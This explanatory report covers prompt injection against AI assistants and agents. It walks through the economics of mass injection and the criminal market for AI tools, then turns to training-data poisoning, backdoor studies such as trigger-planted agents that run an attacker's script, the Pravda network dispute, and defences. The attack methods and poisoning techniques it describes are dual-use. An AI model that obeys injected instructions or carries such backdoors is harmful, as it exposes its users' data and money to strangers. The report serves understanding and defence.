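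An attack by email could be over before a central fix arrives. If an attacker sends a million emails on Monday morning, most of the assistants that will ever read them will probably have done so by Tuesday. A fix on Friday would protect people from the next mailing but not from this one. Central fixes are more useful against payloads that remain on web pages, in shared documents or in an assistant's memory.

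Providers can make some changes much faster than they can retrain a model. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes a central system that holds the rules for Gemini's tools, links and confirmations. When Google learns of a new attack, it can change these rules or block a specific text pattern. Meanwhile, it generates variants of the attack to retrain its detectors, which takes longer. Blocking a pattern stops that payload for all users, but an attacker may only need to reword it.

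The flaws that a provider can fix permanently are usually in ordinary software. Microsoft closed the route that EchoLeak used to get data out. Måløy's self-copying Word document instead exploits Copilot's tendency to follow instructions in a file. Microsoft tried to stop it and failed, even though it controls Copilot and could update it for every customer at once.

#### Products that lag behind

A central fix doesn't protect people who have to install an update themselves, as Amazon Q's users did. A business may also keep an old model because it has tested its product with that model and doesn't want to repeat the tests. Gemini 3 Pro resisted the Arena's old attacks much better than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, so a business that stayed with the older model kept a weakness that Google had already reduced.

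Open models are even harder to repair. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can publish a better version but can't make anybody switch. An attacker can also keep a copy and practise on it indefinitely without any provider noticing. Some open models also have much weaker defences to begin with, as Nvidia's Nemotron did in Gray Swan's tracker.

However, people who run an open model also choose its tools. A small company can let a weak model read invoices and nothing else, which makes it safer from theft than a robust model with access to everything. A payload written for a popular assistant may also rely on tools that the company's own system doesn't have. But many operators install the same agent software with the same default settings, as the thousands of copies of OpenClaw show. They are then exposed to the same payload, just as the customers of one big provider are, but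 no provider can fix all their systems at once.

### If the problem never goes away

The developers don't expect to eliminate prompt injection. Gavish writes that it "is not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on." OpenAI said in December 2025 that it may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that attacks succeed roughly 1% of the time against Anthropic's improved browser safeguards, and describes this as still a meaningful risk. If a million assistants each read a payload that works 1% of the time, it will work on about 10,000 of them. The NCSC's David C had a more basic reason for pessimism, which is that models have no built-in boundary between instructions and data.

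All of these companies sell products that depend on the same models, so they have little reason to exaggerate the weakness. But they may find it convenient to treat the weakness as unavoidable, because the known ways of containing it would make their agents less useful. The design patterns rule out the product that people most want to buy, a general-purpose agent that reads anything, decides what to do about it and acts without asking.

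The case for containment doesn't depend on the developers being wrong. CaMeL is designed on the assumption that the quarantined model will sometimes obey the stranger, and it limits the effect when that happens. The case is strong for tasks whose steps Anna can specify in advance, such as sending a total to her accountant or filing receipts. It is weaker if she wants an assistant to run her whole inbox, because she then depends on the model rarely obeying a stranger's instructions, and on her own attention when the assistant asks for approval.

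Containment also does little to stop attacks in which Anna herself takes the harmful action, as in the phishing campaign that Barracuda reported. Even a quarantined model can describe a phishing email to her as legitimate.

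## When does mass prompt injection pay the attacker?

A defence can protect Anna from a stranger who wants money by making attacks on people like her cost more than they earn, even if it doesn't stop every attack. Long before prompt injection existed, researchers who study the economics of cybercrime used this reasoning to explain why so many possible attacks never happen.

### Scalable and targeted attacks

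In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research sorted attacks by how their cost grows with the number of targets. A scalable attack costs almost the same however many people it reaches. Threatpost's article on Herley's talk, *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, explained that once an attacker has the infrastructure, sending ten million phishing emails costs hardly more than sending five million. A targeted attack takes work for each victim, such as finding out where somebody went to school to answer a security question.

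Scalable attacks reach far more people, so a targeted attacker has to make more money from each victim. To do that, he must be able to see who is worth attacking, and a few people must be worth much more than the rest. Wealth is concentrated in a few people in this way. Herley says fewer than 2% of people in the US have above-average wealth, so an attacker who wants wealth and has to work for each victim will ignore almost everyone. Most people therefore never experience most attacks, even if they are careless.

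An attack that works on one person can lose money when tried on everyone. Florêncio and Herley point out in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) that knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

The stranger's email is a scalable attack if he sends the same text to a million people, and a targeted one if he first finds out who Anna's accountant is and writes a payload around a real invoice. The attack on Cline combined the two, since work on a single target could affect thousands of downloads.

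### The profit formula

Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, argues that an attack for money is sustainable only if the average gain exceeds the cost, counting the failures in the average. For prompt injection, this becomes

*expected profit* = *E* × *c* × *k* × *v* − *C*

- *E* is the number of exposures. In a mailing, it is the number of emails sent multiplied by the share that assistants read.
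- *c* and *k* are, as before, the compliance rate and the share of complying agents with the necessary capability.
- *v* is the average value to the attacker when an agent with that capability complies. Some of these cases will bring him nothing, and the average includes them.
- *C* is the total cost of writing and testing the payload, placing it, and turning whatever it obtains into money.

Researchers have measured *c* far more often than *v*, although *v* may matter more. Herley argues that turning access into money is harder than it looks. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves must recruit "money mules" to receive the money and send it on by a method that banks can't reverse. Because each mule is useful only once or twice, the number of mules limits how much thieves can steal, however many passwords they have.

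The sums he cites are modest. A network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners $2.7 million. Criminals who sold access to infected computers in rich countries got $100 to $180 per thousand, or 10 to 18 cents each. These prices are old, but the stranger would have a similar problem making money from Anna's invoices, which are worth nothing to him until he sells them or uses them in another fraud.

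If a payload gets an agent to delete Anna's files, she may suffer badly, but *v* is zero unless somebody pays the attacker for deleting them. The formula applies only to attackers who want money, so it can't predict what spies or pranksters will do.

### What random reading would earn

In a web survey, Khodayari and colleagues found planted prompts on 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages, or about 8 per million. If assistants read a billion pages chosen at random, they would encounter planted prompts about 8,000 times. At the 0.6% compliance rate of the closed models in the survey, they would comply about 50 times.

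This estimate is rough. The 0.6% comes from only five runs, so the true rate could easily be a third of that or more than twice as high. An assistant that received only plain text would comply more often, which might raise the total to about 200. With small models reading plain text, the total would be about 650.

Most of the prompts that models obeyed would be harmless. Only 13 of the survey's 15,387 prompts tried to steal data, so if models obeyed all kinds equally often, assistants would have to read over 20 billion random pages before one obeyed a data-theft prompt. That assistant would also need access to something worth stealing.

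If all 50 compliances were instead payments of $3, the licence fee in the scam that Zscaler found, they would bring in $150. That money would be split among many people, because the planted pages were on 285 different hosts.

### How attackers raise exposure

An attacker who wanted to make money would not wait for assistants to come across planted pages at random. The simplest way to get more exposures is email, because the attacker chooses how many messages to send. If he sent a million emails and assistants read 10% of them (a made-up figure), he would get about twelve times as many exposures as all the planted pages in the survey would get from a billion random reads.

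An attacker can use search to draw in agents that are more likely to comply. The hidden keywords in Zscaler's first case included "Python", "API Reference" and the name of an error message, according to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*. An agent searching for that error is more likely to accept a licence fee as the solution, so good search placement can raise both the number of exposures and the compliance rate.

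Attackers can also publish software for agents. Palmer (2026), in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools*, reports that the security company ESET found a big rise in suspicious and malicious toolsets. In a campaign called FakeGit, attackers created about 7,600 fraudulent code repositories to spread malware. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) explains that more than 800 of them posed as skills or tool servers for agents so that public registries of AI tools would list them. FakeGit spread ordinary malware, but someone could distribute prompt injections the same way, and an agent might read an installed skill each time it used that skill.

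These methods raise the attacker's costs as well as the number of exposures. A page needs promotion before it ranks well, and a mass mailing needs addresses and servers that spam filters haven't blocked. Herley argues that people are wrong to treat such costs as negligible, because if spam were free, it would overwhelm all other traffic.

### Why it may not pay

A mass attack can be profitable even if it rarely succeeds, so the low compliance rates that sceptics can cite from the web survey and from tests of the most robust models don't by themselves show that such attacks are impractical. Herley calculates that if one person in a million believed a Nigerian prince's offer of easy money, two billion internet users would still include 2,000 victims. A low compliance rate protects people only when each exposure is expensive for the attacker or each success earns very little.

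A better argument is that criminals have easier ways to make money. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (16 November 2026) deals mainly with criminals and spies who run their own AI agents. The group's chief analyst, John Hultquist, says in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that attackers are mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues", only faster and on a larger scale. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a case in which attackers used agents to take over a cloud resource and then plan, build and run a mass theft of login details in under six hours. An attacker who can reliably steal passwords has little reason to gamble on what Anna's assistant will do.

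The attacker can also combine injection with ordinary fraud. In a campaign like the one Barracuda reported, the hidden text adds almost nothing to *C*, so even one extra victim may make it worthwhile. The main risk is that a filter blocks the message because of the hidden text, and the attacker loses victims he would otherwise have had. Injection may therefore pay as part of an ordinary fraud long before it pays on its own.

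An attacker who reaches millions of people also alerts defenders and rival criminals, as Herley points out, and both reduce what he can earn. Planted text is especially easy for rivals to copy because anyone who finds it can read it. Providers can block it for all their users once they notice it. But an attacker who is content with a few hundred victims may escape notice for longer.

Approval steps reduce *k*. If Anna's assistant can't pay without her click, the attacker has to fool both her and the assistant. Zscaler's test didn't include an approval step. But a programmer who has spent an hour on an error might approve a $3 licence without much thought, especially if the assistant recommends it.

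### Why it may start to pay

Google's researchers found mostly pranks and experiments on the web, but they expect attacks to grow in scale and sophistication. They argue that attackers weigh costs against benefits, and that both are changing. Injection used to be difficult, and a hijacked AI system often couldn't carry out a harmful action reliably. Agents are now more capable, which makes them more valuable targets, and attackers have begun to automate their work.

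The first of these changes affects *k* and *v*. An agent that can send email, run commands or make payments is a high-impact target, as Sewani says in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. The table applies the formula to a scam page that asks for $3. The compliance rate comes from Zscaler's test, in which 4 of 26 models paid. The other figures are invented.

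| Situation | Exposures | Compliance | Agents able to pay | Income before costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few agents have payment tools | 10,000 | 15% | 1% | $45 |
| Payment tools become common | 10,000 | 15% | 20% | $900 |
| The page also gets ten times as many readers | 100,000 | 15% | 20% | $9,000 |
| Approval steps then stop nine payments in ten | 100,000 | 15% | 2% | $900 |

If the page costs $1,000 to build and promote, only the third situation is profitable. The compliance rate is the same in every row, so the difference between profit and loss depends only on how many agents visit and how many can pay without asking. The 15% rate is probably too high, because it weights each model equally, and the models that paid may account for little of the real traffic. Developers can also set limits and require approvals when they give agents payment tools, in which case greater capability won't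 raise the attacker's income much.

#### Automated attack writing

Automation could make some targeted attacks scalable, as well as lowering the cost of existing attacks. Herley classes any attack that requires effort for each target as non-scalable. This includes phishing emails that use information about their recipients, and the Nigerian prince scam, which begins with a mass mailing but then requires a person to correspond with everyone who replies. A language model can now do much of this work. In Greshake and colleagues' test, Bing Chat improvised a conversation with its user, and Tan and colleagues had a model revise its phishing recipe after observing how agents responded. If a model can research Anna and write a payload for her inbox for a few cents, an attack once worth trying only on rich people may become profitable against her as well.

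There are signs that criminals have started to automate. In Zscaler's first case, comments explained every step of the payment code, a trait SC Media describes as typical of AI-generated code. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* quotes Google's November report on attack frameworks that generate single-use payloads and adjust their tactics based on the results. Those payloads attack weaknesses in ordinary software, but the same process of adjustment could improve text aimed at an assistant if the attacker could observe its responses.

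The strongest sceptical reply is that automation makes conventional crime cheaper too. According to Google's report, attackers still usually get in through compromised credentials and unpatched systems, but frameworks can exploit these much faster. If the cost of every kind of attack falls by half, injection is no more attractive relative to the alternatives. It becomes more attractive only if automation helps it more than it helps password theft, and no one seems to have measured whether it does.

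#### Payments too small to notice

On the scam pages that Zscaler found, the attacker requested only $1 to $5. Amit Banker, the company's director of security research, suspects that these amounts were deliberate. He told SC Media that they are "small enough to avoid triggering fraud alerts" and stay within an agent's typical spending limit. The option to pay in Ether also removes one of the obstacles that Herley described, since no bank can reverse the transfer and the attacker doesn't need a money mule to receive it.

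But at $3 each, it would take 900,000 payments to match the $2.7 million that the spam network earned. An attacker who asked for $300 would make more than one who asked for $3 unless limits and alerts stopped over 99% of the larger payments (or agents became much less likely to pay). Strict limits may well stop that many, but it isn't obvious that asking for less is more profitable in general.

The best available check on income supports the sceptics' view. The wallet for what seems to be the most carefully designed money-making campaign found so far received no payment of the requested amount. That is a poor result, even allowing for card payments that nobody could trace.

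### What criminals sell and what they earn

*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing indirect injection tools to attack AI agents. Developers may never get these tools to work on a commercial assistant, but sellers may make money from them even if they don't work.

The security company Bitsight studied thousands of posts on 16 underground forums from February to August 2026. Mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and the Model Context Protocol (MCP, a standard for connecting agents to tools) rose by 67% over that period, according to Help Net Security. That figure combines injection with two much broader subjects, so interest in injection alone may have grown by more or less. For example, a criminal asking how to connect his own agent to a tool would add to the total.

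Jailbreaking was still the biggest topic, and discussion of it grew by roughly three quarters. Criminals also talked more about open models, which they can run on rented servers where no provider monitors them. Much of the demand therefore seems to be for models that will obey criminals, rather than ways to hijack assistants like Anna's.

The products on sale fit this pattern. One seller offers MONST3R-AI, an autonomous hacking tool that runs on stolen keys to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google services, so the keys' owners pay for each scan. The seller claims 1,072 findings across 199 scanned computers, but Bitsight couldn't verify the number. A finding may also be only a possible weakness rather than a successful theft.

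Sellers also mislead their customers. Google found that Xanthorox, a service sold as an independent model, relies on jailbroken commercial ones. An advertisement for an injection tool could be just as misleading about how well the tool works.

There is better evidence that people buy criminal AI services. Somebody breached WormGPT, a chatbot marketed to criminals, and exposed the email addresses, payment data and subscription tiers of about 19,000 users. These records came from the service itself, so they are more reliable than an advertisement. They suggest that WormGPT's operators had paying customers, but don't show whether those customers made a profit. Herley thinks that people who sell infrastructure to other criminals probably capture much of the money in cybercrime. Sellers of injection tools could likewise make money even if most of their buyers lost it.

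Google's November report includes large, measured losses from a different crime. IT-Administrator's *Google warnt* describes how thieves take over companies' cloud accounts and use up their paid access to AI models. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, recorded cases with more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day, and the worst case reached $1 million. The thieves can also sell the access, since underground shops offer models through pools of stolen credentials for $0.10 to $25 per million tokens.

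These thieves don't need to manipulate a model with prompts, so their success isn't evidence that injection is profitable. They also earn less than their victims lose. One reseller that Bitsight found charged $0.053 per million input tokens for a model whose developer charged $1.12. If a thief sold stolen access at the same discount, he would earn less than $5,000 from usage that cost the victim $100,000.

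Attackers can also exploit an agent without manipulating its model. A North Korean group that Google calls MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE attacked cryptocurrency platforms in the US and Europe by changing a settings file for Claude Code, according to Hindustan Times. When a user started Claude Code, it automatically downloaded a backdoor, so the model's vulnerability to prompt injection didn't matter. This was a targeted attack in Herley's sense, on businesses with enough money to justify the effort.

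At least one group that steals for profit, TeamPCP, uses prompt injection. Google has tracked the group through large-scale compromises of PyPI, npm and Docker Hub, from which programmers download software. SecurityBrief Asia reports that it also used prompt injection to influence how AI systems analysed its malicious code. As with the phishing emails that Barracuda found, the injection supported an attack that could make money without it. It isn't known how many AI scanners the group fooled, or whether it made more money as a result.

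## Can planted text corrupt what a model learns?

A payload in an email works only while the email is in a model's context. If Anna deletes the stranger's message and clears her assistant's memory, the assistant behaves as it did before. Data poisoning lasts longer because it changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers. The attacker plants text where a developer will collect it for training. The resulting change affects everyone who uses the model, including people who never opened the attacker's page.

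An attacker who plants text in training data gives up speed and control. An injection sent by email can work the same morning, but a poisoned page has no effect until the developer trains another model, and the attacker may never learn whether the developer used it. He also can't test the page on his own account first, as he could with an injection.

There is much more evidence that data poisoning is feasible than that it has changed a model the public uses. Warnings about it often combine these two claims with a third, that people have attempted it.

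### Getting into the training data

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token across billions of documents, many of them from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In post-training, the developer uses smaller, usually private datasets to turn the model into an assistant or agent. Anyone can publish a web page, so an outsider has a much better chance of planting text in the pretraining data.

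Early research on poisoning mostly assumed that an attacker could somehow change the training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, worked out how an attacker could do this and what it would cost. They studied datasets such as LAION-400M, which contain captions and the web addresses of images but not the images themselves, so each developer has to download them. Some of the domains in those addresses had expired. Anyone who bought one could put a different picture at the old address, and later developers would download it and pair it with the original caption. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images.

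The other method used Wikipedia, where volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes. Many developers train on a periodic copy of the site, though, and the copying program went through the articles in a predictable order. An attacker who edited an article just before the program reached it could get his text into the copy, even if a volunteer soon removed it from the site.

Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a dataset of this size, and they told the datasets' maintainers about the flaws. Maintainers of six of the ten datasets studied then added integrity checks. They publish a short code computed from each file, which lets a developer detect any later change. The $60 price is therefore mostly of historical interest, and it never covered corrupting a chatbot.

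#### Where planted text gets lost

An attacker who has no web page can plant text in comments on other people's pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how many such comments would reach a training dataset. They copied 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, replaced real comments in the copies with planted ones, and ran the copies through the software that prepares data for Olmo 3, an open model.

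| Step | How the attacker can fail | Share that gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a place to comment | The page has no comments | 3.4% |
| Text extraction | The software discards the comment along with menus and other clutter | 71.9% |
| Rule-based filters | The page is too short, too repetitive or on a blocklist | 28.8% |
| Language filters | The page doesn't appear to be in English | 40.4% |
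| Quality filter | A classifier gives the page a low score | 47.1% |

Multiplied together, these give about 0.13%. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the dataset would have to try about 190,000 random pages. If he skipped pages without comments, he would need only about 6,300 successful comments, provided the archive included those pages. He would probably have to attempt more than that, because spam protection on real sites, which Graf and colleagues didn't test, would block some comments.

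Graf and colleagues found that text planted in advertisements filled in by scripts wouldn't reach Common Crawl's dataset, because Common Crawl saves the page as the server sends it, without running those scripts. Some developers also have a model rewrite web pages before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this removed gibberish and repeated instructions but preserved about two-thirds of false claims in ordinary prose.

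An attacker usually gets several chances, since developers collect pages repeatedly and planted text can stay online for a year or more.

### The 250-document experiment

Researchers used to measure poison as a percentage of the training data, often 0.1%. If an attack needs a fixed percentage, larger models are harder to poison because developers train them on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). Most of the team worked at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute or the Alan Turing Institute.

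The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). In the main comparison, they used about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, so the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text at random, and repeated every set-up three times.

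The aim was to plant a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The trigger was the word "SUDO" in angle brackets. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the association would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish.

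Anthropic's team chose this harmless behaviour partly because they could measure it straight after pretraining. They used perplexity, which is higher when a text's tokens are harder to predict. When adding the trigger raised perplexity by 50, the text was already visibly worse. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100 documents.

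#### Why the count matters

The poisoned share of the training data is

*share* = *n* × *L* / *D*

where *n* is the number of poisoned documents, *L* their average length and *D* the total number of training tokens. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000. That was 0.0035% of the smallest model's 12 billion tokens but only 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion, and the attack worked on both.

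An attacker who needed 0.1% of the data would have to place about 155,000 such documents to poison the 13-billion-parameter model, and more for a larger one. If 250 documents are enough at any size, a larger model takes no extra work to poison, and may even be easier because its developer collects text from more places.

Clean documents almost never contain the trigger, which may be why adding more of them does little to weaken the association. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in post-training. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B (trained it further on a small dataset) to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. But when they continued training another backdoored model on clean text alone, the backdoor slowly weakened.

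Anthropic argues that the result helps attackers less than it seems to, because their main difficulty was always getting text into the dataset. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. Graf and colleagues combine their inclusion rate with Souly and colleagues' figure of 250 documents, which is risky because the planted comments averaged 37.5 words, far shorter than Souly and colleagues' documents, and rewriting removed the kind of gibberish those documents contained.

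Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive realistic post-training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that producing gibberish is much simpler than stealing data, and that the largest model Souly's team tested was far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

### Harder behaviours and later training

Earlier studies of poisoned pretraining data had tested only the text chatbots write, not the actions agents take. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's script.

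They tried two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of punctuation, which an attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name. Such paths would occur naturally on that company's computers, so the attacker would have nothing more to do after the poisoning.

After all the clean training, the largest agent produced the malicious command for 92.7% of prompts with the file-path trigger and 10.5% with the rare string. These rates are high partly because the team gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if the command appeared in any of them. On an ordinary set of command-line tasks, the poisoned agents produced the command 0.0% of the time.

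The planted documents worked best when they stated the rule as if it were a fact, for example in a note about a software update. Others showed sample conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger. With the file-path trigger, the statements led to the 92.7% rate and the conversations to only 3.2%. The statements are also harder to filter out, because a technical note looks much less suspicious than a scripted conversation.

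But 0.1% of the data was about 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues also did a single training run with only 2,500, and that agent produced the command for 1.4% of prompts with the rare string. So this backdoor can survive post-training, but planting it reliably seems to take far more than 250 documents.

Other experiments suggest that the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs depends on what the model is meant to learn. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 attempts to plant hidden tool calls by fine-tuning a model with 4 billion parameters. No attempt with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when those examples made up almost half the data, and success became common at about 1,000. As in Souly and colleagues' tests, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports tests that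 used at most 50 poisoned examples to train adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that people add to an existing model. A model with 7 billion parameters needed fewer poisoned examples than one with 1.5 billion.

#### Shifting an opinion

An attacker may want to influence the model's ordinary answers instead of planting a trigger. Graf and colleagues trained models on comments that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the attacker's choice 71.5% of the time after pretraining, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. Most of the effect was gone after clean post-training, when the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%.

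Post-training removed more of the bias in larger models, whereas Hu and colleagues' backdoors grew stronger with model size. This may be because post-training includes many ordinary questions and answers, which could correct a general bias, but no examples containing the trigger. The two studies also tested very different behaviours and measured them in very different ways, and both used models far smaller than commercial ones, so neither trend can be assumed to hold in a leading model.

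### Attempts to poison training data

Some people who object to AI companies copying their work now try to spoil the data. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied two kinds of tool. A tarpit traps a crawler in an endless maze of generated pages, mainly to waste its time. A poisoning service gives the crawler text or code that looks normal but contains deliberate mistakes.

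The team searched for output from three sites whose addresses people had disclosed on Reddit, and found 564 distinct documents in Common Crawl. They also found one tarpit page in FineWeb, a public dataset made for pretraining. People have therefore tried this, and some of the output has reached data that developers use.

Comparing these 564 documents with Souly and colleagues' 250 is misleading because the 250 were all designed to teach one association with one trigger, while the 564 contain many unrelated errors or meaningless text. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues don't report that any model learned something false from the 564 documents.

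Their tests of filters are more worrying. They found invented facts, misused functions or broken logic in 66.5% of code samples from a service named Poison Fountain. A public filtering system still accepted 93.6% of the Poison Fountain code, compared with 95.0% of real code. Adding a full stop to each paragraph of tarpit text raised the share that passed the filters from 16.4% to 91.9%. The filters check whether a document looks like good writing or working code, but don't check whether it is correct.

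### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known case of mass publication apparently aimed at language models is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. The network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. It mostly republishes material from Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources. The Decoder reports that one of its sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, an oddly small audience for propaganda aimed at people.

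The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, suggested that the network might be publishing for chatbots instead, and named this practice "LLM grooming". Its researchers describe this only as a potential intent in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the false claims 33% of the time (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*).

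Sadeghi and Blachez write about "retrieved data", the pages a chatbot finds when it searches the web for an answer. A chatbot can repeat a false claim from a page it has just read, even if its developer never trained it on that site. Many people nevertheless took the audit as proof that the network had poisoned the models' training. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's summary of the audit, for example, states that the articles enter the training data of major chatbots.

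The dates of some stories also suggest retrieval. The full set runs from April 2022 to February 2025, and NewsGuard published its results on 6 March 2025. Developers normally stop collecting training data months before they release a model, so a chatbot that repeated one of the newest stories had almost certainly found it by searching.

#### The reply about gaps in reliable sources

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) conclude instead that chatbots' references to Kremlin disinformation "reflect information gaps, not manipulation", in *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*, an appendix to their study of the dispute. Such a gap, often called a data void, occurs when few reliable sources cover a question. A data void also explains why chatbots repeated the BBC reporter's claims about hot dogs.

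On this view, NewsGuard's 33% figure doesn't measure how often chatbots repeat propaganda in general, because the audit asked about false stories that the network had already spread. Ordinary questions about the war in Ukraine would bring up many better sources. When Alyukov and colleagues asked a NewsGuard-style question about whether President Zelensky had banned Truth Social, an American social network, the answers contained no references to Pravda sites. Their audit was small and preliminary, so it can't rule out an effect on other questions or in other languages.

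Both explanations can be true. Someone who wants to influence chatbots would benefit from finding gaps and filling them, and the result would look the same as an accident. Lawfare similarly attributes some chatbot errors to stories that had spread so widely that they appeared in search results, and others to deliberate attempts at corruption. The reply therefore explains well why the false claims reached users, but it is weaker evidence about what the network intended.

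The remedy depends on whether the chatbot retrieved the false claim or learned it in training. A company can block a site to stop its chatbot from retrieving its pages, but that won't remove a false claim already in the model's weights.

#### Telling retrieval from training

A tester can start by switching off web search and asking again. If the false claim disappears, it probably came from the search results. If it remains, the tester should check whether the claim was published before the model's training cutoff and whether other sites made the same claim, since the model could have learned it from any of them.

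*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's digital research lab (DFRLab), describes a more direct test. The researchers used the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, which had been pretrained but not post-trained. They gave it the opening sentence of a January 2023 article from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model produced the rest of the article almost word for word. It had no web access, so the text must have come from its training.

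That is good evidence that state propaganda got into the training data of a widely available model, but it doesn't show that anyone successfully attacked the model, because RT may have written the article only for human readers. A model that can complete an article also won't necessarily repeat its claims when somebody asks about Ukraine.

DFRLab couldn't usefully test Llama for content from the Pravda network, because the model's training data ends in December 2023 and most of the network's articles are newer. It found about 40,000 of the network's English pages in Common Crawl by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. DFRLab expects these pages to skew future models, but its other results suggest they might not. Common Crawl also held nearly 10,000 pages from an older Russian operation, and Llama couldn't reproduce any of the ones the researchers tried. Meta may have filtered those pages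 out, or Llama may have been trained on them without memorising them.

DFRLab also claims that retraining a model from scratch is the only way to remove harmful content from its weights. This is probably too pessimistic, because clean training weakened both the backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted and the bias that Graf and colleagues planted. But nobody has shown that clean training can remove every such effect, as Hu and colleagues' agents demonstrate.

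Researchers can also measure the effect of propaganda by training a model on it. *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* describes giving Llama 2 13B extra pretraining on Chinese state media or on general web text, then comparing how favourable its answers became. Hendrix (2026), in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, reports that the resulting article in *Nature* shows how state control of the media can influence a model's answers. A government could have this influence without trying to poison training data, by controlling much of what people publish in its language.

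None of this shows that the Pravda network has changed the weights of a commercial chatbot, and no study described here reports a backdoor that an outsider planted in such a model through the public web.

### What a developer can check

Provenance is a record of where data came from and who changed it. With a good record, a developer who discovers a poisoned site can find every document from it and identify the models trained on them. The integrity codes that Carlini and colleagues recommended are one part of such a record. They show whether a file has changed since the maintainer listed it, but they don't detect a page that was malicious from the start.

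Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately from the rest of a page, trusting pages less if anyone can post on them without an account, and comparing older and newer copies to find added text. These measures make poisoning through comments harder, but they do nothing about an attacker who owns the site, as the Pravda network does.

If a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough to corrupt a model, filters have to be very accurate. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10,000 poisoned documents reach the final filter and the attacker needs 250 to get through. A filter that removes 97% of them still leaves 300. Removing that much ordinary-looking prose would probably also throw away a lot of good text.

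Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) showed in *Winter Soldier* that a model can learn a planted response from data in which that response never appears, so a filter that searches the data for the harmful output would find nothing.

A developer can also test the finished model, but ordinary capability tests won't reveal a backdoor, because it stays inactive without its trigger. Hu and colleagues' largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean one. Testers can prove that a backdoor exists if they happen to use its trigger, but they can't rule one out, however many normal answers they get. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) reviews more specialised defences and finds that many require something the developer may not have, such as a clean copy of the model or advance knowledge of the attacker's chosen behaviour.

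Defences that limit an agent's actions also help here. Hu and colleagues recommend sandboxes, restricted permissions and checks on commands before they run. A sandbox that blocks unknown downloads will stop the attacker's script whether the agent got the instruction from an email or learned it in training, but it won't correct a biased answer about Boeing.

### What an outsider can't check

Most leading developers don't publish their training data. An outsider can search Common Crawl for a suspicious page, but can't tell whether the developer used that copy, filtered it out or collected the page separately. The completion test that DFRLab used works best on a base model, which companies that sell access to a chatbot rarely offer.

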